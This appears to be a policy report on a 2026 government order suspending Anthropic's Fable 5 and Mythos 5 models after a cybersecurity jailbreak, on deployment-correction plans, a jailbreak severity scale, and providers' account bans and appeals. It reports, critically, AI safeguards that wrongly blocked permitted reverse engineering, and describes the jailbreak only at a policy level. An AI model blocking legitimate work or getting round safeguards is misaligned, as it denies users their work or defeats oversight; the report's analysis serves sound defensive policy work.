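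Whether the order was suitable depends on which abilities the jailbreak exposed. If only Mythos has them, removing the model took a unique tool away from attackers, but if Kimi K2.7 has them too, attackers lost nothing. Nationality was also a strange criterion for this danger. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost it. The criterion fits the fear of Chinese copying better, but Anthropic already blocked access from China, and Britain was not suspected of copying.

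Officials could argue that the controls were necessary because they had first tried the milder course of asking for a voluntary withdrawal. They called the controls a last resort. A quick patch was not an obvious alternative, because a request to read code and fix its flaws looks like ordinary programming. Anthropic might have had to block most coding to be safe.

Even that would have spared everyone who used Fable 5 to draft letters or analyse sales. The case for necessity is weaker still for Mythos 5. The jailbreak was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it gave little reason to withdraw a model that only trusted partners could use. If one partner was suspect, the government could have had that partner cut off, as a source close to Anthropic says the government had done with a telecoms company weeks before. The list of 26 June shows that a narrower order was workable.

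Balancing is where the argument for acting before the facts are settled has most force. An attacker who gets a new weapon on Friday night can use it by Saturday, and nobody can undo the break-ins on Monday, whereas a suspended model can come back. Since users lose access whether or not the jailbreak is serious, a suspension is worthwhile when

*p* × *G* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the jailbreak opens Mythos's full abilities, *G* the damage this would allow each day beyond what other models allow, and *D* the daily loss to users.

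If 200 million people each lose 10 euro cents a day because Opus 4.8 answers them instead of the suspended model, the total loss is €20 million a day. If attackers with the model's full abilities could do €2 billion of damage a day, suspension is justified when the probability of that damage is above 1%. An official who had heard from Amazon, five other companies and the NSA could reasonably believe it was. Without Opus 4.8 as a substitute, the loss might be €1 per person a day, and the required probability would rise to 10%.

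The same calculation is a reason not to let the suspension run on. Once tests show that weaker models can do the same things, *p* might fall to 0.1%. The suspension then prevents €2 million of expected damage a day and still costs €20 million. Testing the prompts on a few other models should take days at most. On the evidence now public, then, the government had a respectable case for a short emergency suspension of Fable 5, but a poor one for an 18-day suspension with no deadline. The order did not require the government to reconsider it, and Kessler told Congress that letters of this kind don't necessarily go through the same review by other departments as licence applications.

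### Anthropic's response

After the letter arrived, Anthropic aimed to obey the law and avoid criminal penalties. Shutting everything off was certain to achieve that, but it is harder to judge whether Anthropic needed to go so far.

A full shutdown of Fable 5 was probably the only lawful choice on the first night. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign IP addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and could not feasibly ask hundreds of millions of people for documents over a weekend.

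The withdrawal of Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic knew who each partner was and could have asked them to certify that only US citizens and permanent residents would use the model. Security teams could then have kept finding flaws with some of their staff. But a single foreign colleague who borrowed a login could have exposed Anthropic to prosecution, and the company expected the dispute to end quickly. That expectation justified cutting off every partner for a few days, but it was a weak reason by the second week. Even so, any such arrangement would have needed the government's agreement, and officials were then insisting on a fix.

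Anthropic kept its response proportionate by leaving its other models running. A nervous company might also have withdrawn Opus 4.8, since that model could do what had alarmed the government. Withdrawing it would have been overcompliance, because the order did not mention it.

Anthropic's earlier decision not to pause Fable 5 when officials first asked is more open to criticism. On the invented figures above, a three-day pause would have cost users €60 million, compared with €360 million for 18 days. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. A safety-minded company that has called its model dangerous should also expect officials to believe it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company describes its product as a munition,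 a government will eventually agree.

Amodei's reply was fair. Nobody had shown Anthropic evidence of serious danger, and if a phone call without details is enough to remove a model, any company that can reach a minister can get a rival's model removed. Anthropic also doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak, so withdrawing a model after each one would leave none on the market. The two sides could have agreed to a 48-hour pause in return for the evidence, but the published accounts don't show that either proposed it.

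### A plan from 2023

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that AI companies prepare to restrict a model after release, because testing beforehand won't catch every danger and users keep finding new ways to make a model more capable. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where companies plan their response to a break-in before one occurs. It covers only models that the developer still controls, usually through an API.

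Companies can limit particular users' access, how often people can use the model, its abilities or features, and what people may use it for. They can combine these measures, with shutdown as the last resort. In one example, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company holds an emergency meeting, keeps full access for safety-critical customers on a trusted list, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem.

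| Option in the framework | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Partial limits | None before the shutdown; the new classifier added one on 1 July |
| Trusted-user list | None on 12 June; Mythos 5 returned to listed organisations on 26 June |
| Fallback version | Opus 4.8 stayed available, but customers had to redirect their own software |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Both models went offline within about five hours of the letter; whether Anthropic had practised is not public |

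The government and Anthropic used the options in roughly the reverse order, starting with the shutdown, then drawing up a list, and ending with the partial limit.

That order can be right. In another of the framework's examples, users of a leaked model break through a company's filters faster than the company can repair them, so it withdraws its model from everyone. It considers keeping access open for trusted customers but decides that attackers could hack into their accounts. Amazon's jailbreak was a single technique held by researchers who had reported it. Had it been spreading online and producing working attacks, the same reasoning would have supported withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone.

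O'Brien and colleagues mostly consider cases where a developer finds the danger itself and decides how to respond. They recommend planning with government agencies, but they did not foresee an agency ordering the shutdown without sharing its evidence. They also discuss letting several parties trigger a stop, as at Toyota, where any worker can halt the production line. That works in a factory because people inspect the fault at once and the line soon restarts. A government that wants the same power over a model needs a similar duty to investigate promptly and restore access.

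A provider can prepare for both kinds of withdrawal. Before release, it should agree with officials what evidence would justify each measure and whom officials should call outside working hours. It should keep the previous model running with enough spare capacity to take over the traffic, and practise the switch. It should also know which customers would be harmed most by losing the model, and hold any proof of identity or location that a restriction might require, so that it can keep access open for a short list of trusted customers from the first hour. Under the framework, contracts should also warn customers of such measures and require fallback plans wherever an interruption could cause serious harm.

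Customers should also prepare for losing access to a model. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) shows developers who use Vercel how to list substitute models, which the gateway tries in order when Anthropic refuses a request to Fable 5. The list takes a line or two of code. Testing that the substitutes do the job takes longer, and customers should do it before they need them.

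### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0, which is merely informative, to 4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
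- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily attackers can find out about it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated level 0. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level, which raters can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix was expected.

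Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

When it was published, the scale was, in Anthropic's words, an "early draft", open for comments and not binding. It also came from a company with much to gain from low ratings. CNAS had proposed a rival in late June. The government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA would reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would then judge how widely it works, whether it keeps working in long conversations and when the model works independently, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could use it. Depending on the severity, the response could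 be a patch, checks on users' identities, or cutting off the public.

By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would have rated 0 on the scale, because ordinary models could do what it made possible, and a patch would have been more than enough. The officials said it opened the full abilities of Mythos, which would have put it near the top. The scale would not have settled that disagreement on 12 June, but both sides would have known which test could. It would not have addressed the suspected Chinese access, which was not a jailbreak of Fable 5, or the officials' distrust of Anthropic.

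A rating would have had more effect if someone independent had to produce it by a deadline. Rasser, who works at a technology policy organisation, proposes a new agency that would check a claimed threat within 72 hours and could then order a proportionate, temporary remedy. The agency would have to issue a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. For Fable 5, the first check would have been due on 15 June, and a finding like Anthropic's would have supported a patch and monitoring while the model stayed online. The government would need more staff for this, because the center that Rasser wants to build on has only roughly 30.

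## Notice, appeal and restoring access

The agency that Rasser proposes would have had 72 hours to check whether Fable 5 was dangerous. A customer who loses a single account rarely has a deadline like that to rely on. Any provider that suspends enough accounts will suspend some by mistake, so the harm depends heavily on how long the mistakes last:

harm to innocent customers = wrongful cut-offs × days until access returns × loss per day

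Better detection makes wrongful cut-offs rarer, and notice, reasons and appeals shorten those that still happen. The customer often knows something the provider doesn't, such as that a client gave permission for a security test. These procedures matter at the necessity step of the proportionality test because a suspension with a working appeal stops an abuser just as well as one without, and does less harm to everyone else.

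### What European law guarantees

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers all hosting providers, including cloud companies. A host that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user clear and specific reasons by the time the suspension starts. It must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term that applies, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision. An email that mentions only "a violation of our usage policy" does not meet these requirements.

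The article covers decisions about content that users provide, so it doesn't apply to cutoffs over unpaid bills or, probably, to regional limits. A host also has to give reasons only to people whose contact details it has, which leaves out most downstream users.

Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act protect users of all but small online platforms, but they don't cover customers of cloud infrastructure. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not rely on software alone to resolve them. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually for little or nothing. That body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. A wait that long could ruin a shop that has lost its only sales channel, even if it is tolerable for someone whose post was deleted.

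AI companies fit awkwardly into these categories. Anthropic considers only "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service to be covered by the Act, so a European user may be entitled to reasons for one restriction on an account but not for another.

A 2019 EU regulation protects businesses that reach consumers through online platforms such as marketplaces and app stores. A platform that ends its whole service to a business must send its reasons at least 30 days in advance. It can skip the notice period if the law requires faster action, if national law recognises an imperative reason for termination, or if it can show that the business repeatedly broke its terms. For a suspension, it need only give reasons by the time the suspension begins. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary cloud hosting or model APIs, though it might cover an AI company's store for other firms' apps. In November 2025 the European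 Commission proposed to repeal the regulation because newer laws overlap with it, but the notice rule would stay in force until the end of 2032.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in its two Facebook judgments of 29 July 2021. Facebook had deleted posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily blocked the accounts of the users who wrote them. The court accepted that Facebook could ban speech that German law allows. Facebook could also wait until after deleting a post to inform the user, but before suspending an account it had to give notice and reasons, then reconsider in light of the user's reply. It could suspend an account before hearing from the user only in narrow exceptions defined in its terms. Because its terms promised none of this, Facebook had to restore the posts.

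### Five providers' appeal routes

The large providers' written rules differ most in what they offer before a suspension and in what happens to stored data. The contract terms for the three cloud companies are the 2025 versions.

| Provider | Chance to respond first | Where to appeal | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warnings for some violations | Link in the notice, or a web form | Export from the settings requires a login |
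| Anthropic | "Reasonable efforts" to notify business customers | Web form | At least one banned user could still export conversations |
| Google Cloud | 24 hours to correct a breach, with exceptions | Appeal page in the cloud console | Suspension can block backups too |
| AWS | Usually 24 hours to answer an abuse report | AWS support | 30 days to retrieve it, but not if AWS ends the contract for breach |
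| Microsoft | Notice, unless it must act at once | Microsoft support | 90 days to extract it after a subscription ends |

Providers' promises about data are weakest for the customers who most need them. AWS gives customers who leave on good terms 30 days to retrieve their data, but those it accuses of a breach have no such right. Microsoft's 90 days start only when a subscription ends, so they don't help a customer like Nayara, the Indian oil company, which complains of losing its data during a suspension.

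On its help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI asks users to send their account details and any relevant context. It says "our team" will review the appeal and respond "as promptly as possible", but gives no deadline. Users can appeal against a warning in the same way, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*, so some can correct a mistake before they lose access. Anthropic's email to the Argentine firm Belo was vague, so the firm had little to respond to.

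Actual waits vary far more than the written promises. Google reopened the account of Railway, a hosting company, after nine minutes, but Railway's services took hours to recover. Belo waited 15 hours. A security researcher whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 waited 11 days.

### The researcher and the television

The researcher, who posts as log4j, had used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to reverse engineer the software of a 2025 Samsung television. On 23 October, two days after publishing some of this work, log4j wrote that OpenAI had banned the account for "cyber abuse". The ban also took away about $500 in credit, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). By log4j's account, the work involved only the researcher's own device and no search for vulnerabilities.

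Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes people who used AI to revive abandoned gadgets or remove advertising from their televisions until they ran into warnings, refusals and account restrictions. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* cites a user who reported on 12 October that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after such work.

On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that Codex users were allowed to reverse engineer, and that a fix was coming. On 3 November log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and said it had restored access.

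Gogineni's post is public, but it wasn't a formal company statement. The apology email is known only from log4j's screenshot. It doesn't mention reverse engineering, so the link between the television and the ban rests on log4j's account and the timing. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) misattributes to the email Gogineni's statement that OpenAI had never prohibited reverse engineering.

If the screenshot is genuine, the most avoidable part of the delay came after 26 October. By then an OpenAI engineer had said that such blocks were mostly mistakes, yet log4j waited eight more days. By 10 November OpenAI had not said how many accounts the problem had affected or whether it would restore other banned users' accounts. When a provider learns that a rule is closing accounts by mistake, it should review together all the accounts that rule has closed, because a user with few followers may never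 get an engineer's attention.

An apology may also come too late to keep a customer. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told Koebler that he was buying hardware to run open-weight models himself because the big companies' restrictions "randomly change without warning". OpenAI's safeguards can't monitor how he uses those models on his own hardware.

### The closures of November 2026

Four days after log4j's good news, ChatGPT users began to report the wave of closures that included subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI's support account told a user on the company's forum that it could not handle appeals there and directed the user to the usual email link and form, 凤凰网 reported. It gave no reason for the closure, and OpenAI had made no announcement by the evening of 8 November, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

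The rest of the evidence comes from users. Most of the users in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), which labels the reports unverified, said they received no email and learned of the closure when they tried to log in. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) describes a user who claimed to have paid for ChatGPT for about four years. The user said OpenAI rejected a first appeal within minutes and a longer second one in about a minute, and concluded that nobody could have read the second. If those times are right, the user is probably correct, and OpenAI's page is misleading when it promises a review by its team. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of appeals that a person reads.

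Without an explanation, people guessed at the cause. 机器之心 lists several theories, including a crackdown on resold API credits and model copying, a new limit on how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, and a clear-out of accounts before new usage policies took effect on 20 November. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) says that software selected the accounts in bulk without individual review, but it appears to rely on users' reports. Many of the closures may have been justified, since resellers were prominent among the accounts reportedly affected. But a family that shares a card would need to send OpenAI different evidence from a customer with a stolen password, and neither could tell from a login error what to send.

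### Getting everything back

Reopening an account doesn't always restore what the customer had. After a similar wave of complaints in June 2026, one user reported getting their account back with an apology but on the free plan, according to *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro*. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, another user says OpenAI admitted the error and promised to restore access but never did.

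OpenAI did better after its fault of 5 June, when it also emailed the owners of restored accounts about their subscriptions, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). It may still have missed some affected users. In a separate thread also titled *Account Deactivated*, a user who received a ban email that same day reports that their appeal was automatically rejected and that they lost years of work. OpenAI's support account suggested appealing again but could not say how long that would take. The ban may have been unrelated to the fault, but the date alone was a good reason for a human to check whether it was.

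A provider should record what each suspension changes, including the plan, credit, keys, stored files and running services, and reverse every change when it restores access. It should also remove the mistaken flag. Otherwise the same system may suspend the customer again, or close a relative's account for being linked to a banned one.

### Whether reasons teach abusers to evade

Providers worry that explaining their decisions will help abusers. Suppose a provider tells a fraudster, "We closed your account because you connected through a server that 40 banned accounts had used." The fraudster now knows what to change. Someone with thousands of fake accounts could experiment, varying one detail at a time and comparing the replies. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument, since Article 17 doesn't require providers to give reasons for acting against deceptive commercial content posted in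 bulk.

The worry is about disclosing how the provider detected the abuse, but an innocent customer mainly needs to know what the provider thinks they did. "Cyber abuse" is vague, but log4j learned enough from it to explain about the television, and a real attacker would learn almost nothing new. A provider can usually give such a category at once.

When a provider closes an account for being linked to another closed account, telling the customer only the category of violation isn't enough for an appeal, because nobody can disprove a link to an account they can't identify. The provider can instead ask which devices, payment cards and networks the customer shares with others. An innocent student could then mention the computer in a shared flat, and a reviewer could compare that answer with the undisclosed evidence without revealing which item triggered the ban.

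The provider can release more information as the risk of disclosure falls.

| Stage | What the provider does | What it may still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| At suspension | Names the category, explains how to appeal and allows downloads, unless the files are dangerous | Details of the conduct, and how it found out |
| Within a day | Has a person check accounts that others depend on, and gives essential services temporary access | The same |
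| When the investigation ends, or after two weeks | Describes the conduct and gives dates | How it found out |
| Before termination | Has a second person read the evidence and the customer's reply | How it found out |

Two weeks is a judgment, not an established standard. If a court or the police forbid disclosure for longer, the provider can set a date to reconsider it.

A provider can allow temporary access while blocking the suspected abuse. If someone appears to be sending scam emails from an ambulance dispatcher's account, the provider can switch off outgoing email and leave the dispatch system running for 48 hours. Leaving it running would be a mistake if an intruder controlled the whole account, so the provider should first call a known contact at the ambulance service.

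Human review helps only if the reviewer has more information than the software had and is free to disagree with it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. EU data protection law restricts such decisions when they seriously affect a person, which clearly covers a driver's loss of livelihood but might not cover the loss of a free chat account.

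People cannot review every termination when a company bans millions of accounts in half a year. The provider can reserve human review for accounts that have a payment history, stored work or people who depend on them, and let software close accounts that bots have just opened.

### What faster review costs

Suppose a provider wrongly suspends 10,000 users a year, and all of them appeal. Cutting each user's wait from 11 days, as in the log4j case, to one day would reduce lost access from 110,000 user-days a year to 10,000.

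Reviewers also have to read appeals from people the provider rightly suspended. If one appeal in ten is justified, close to the success rate Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, the provider receives 100,000 appeals. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 25,000 hours, a year's work for about 15 full-time staff. At €40 an hour, this costs €1 million, or €10 for each user-day saved. That expense is easy to justify for a programmer who can't work without the account, but hard to justify for someone who uses a free account twice a month.

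But this calculation greatly overstates the cost of answering faster, because a provider that takes 11 days to answer has to read the same appeals, at the same cost of €1 million. If about 274 appeals arrive each day, 15 people can keep up with them whether the queue is one day long or eleven. To shorten the queue from eleven days to one, the provider only has to clear the extra 2,740 appeals once. That takes 685 hours and costs €27,400, or 27 cents per user-day saved in the first year.

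Appeals don't arrive evenly. If one faulty rule produced 10,000 appeals in a day, reading them all by the next evening would take more than 300 people. The provider can instead have six or seven people read a random sample of 200. If most of those users are innocent, it can restore everyone the rule flagged, perhaps with lower usage limits until someone has checked the rest.

Reviewers will also let some abusers back in. If they restore 1% of the 90,000 who deserved their suspension, 900 abusers return, and if each does €200 of damage, the total is €180,000. A slow review makes as many of these mistakes as a fast one, unless reviewers become careless when they hurry. The provider can test for this by having a second person recheck a sample of decisions. Where an abuser could do catastrophic damage, the provider should take longer to review the case and restore only the harmless functions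 in the meantime.

### What a provider should publish

The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. Providers that moderate content automatically must also estimate their tools' error rate. Anthropic completes the Act's reporting templates for the parts of Claude.ai it considers covered, and notes that the format doesn't always suit this kind of service.

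A median response time can also hide long delays. If software rejects 510 of 1,000 appeals within a minute and people take two months to decide the other 490, the median is a minute or less.

Reasons for bans and random audits would show how often a provider is wrong. To judge how well it corrects itself, outsiders would also need:

- the time to a final decision on appeals, including the slowest 5%, with separate figures for those that a person read;
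- the time until restored customers had their service, plan and data back;
- the number of mistakes that the provider found itself, without an appeal;
- the number of suspended accounts that served other people, with a rough count of downstream users;
- how many suspended customers could download their data or had temporary access;
- a dated report on each mass error, with its cause and the number of accounts affected.

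Totals like these reveal little about detection methods. A very detailed breakdown could show abusers which offences a provider seldom catches, but the provider can merge small categories and let an independent auditor see the details it withholds. The public would have learned a good deal about the closures of November 2026 just from knowing how many accounts OpenAI closed that week and how many it later restored.
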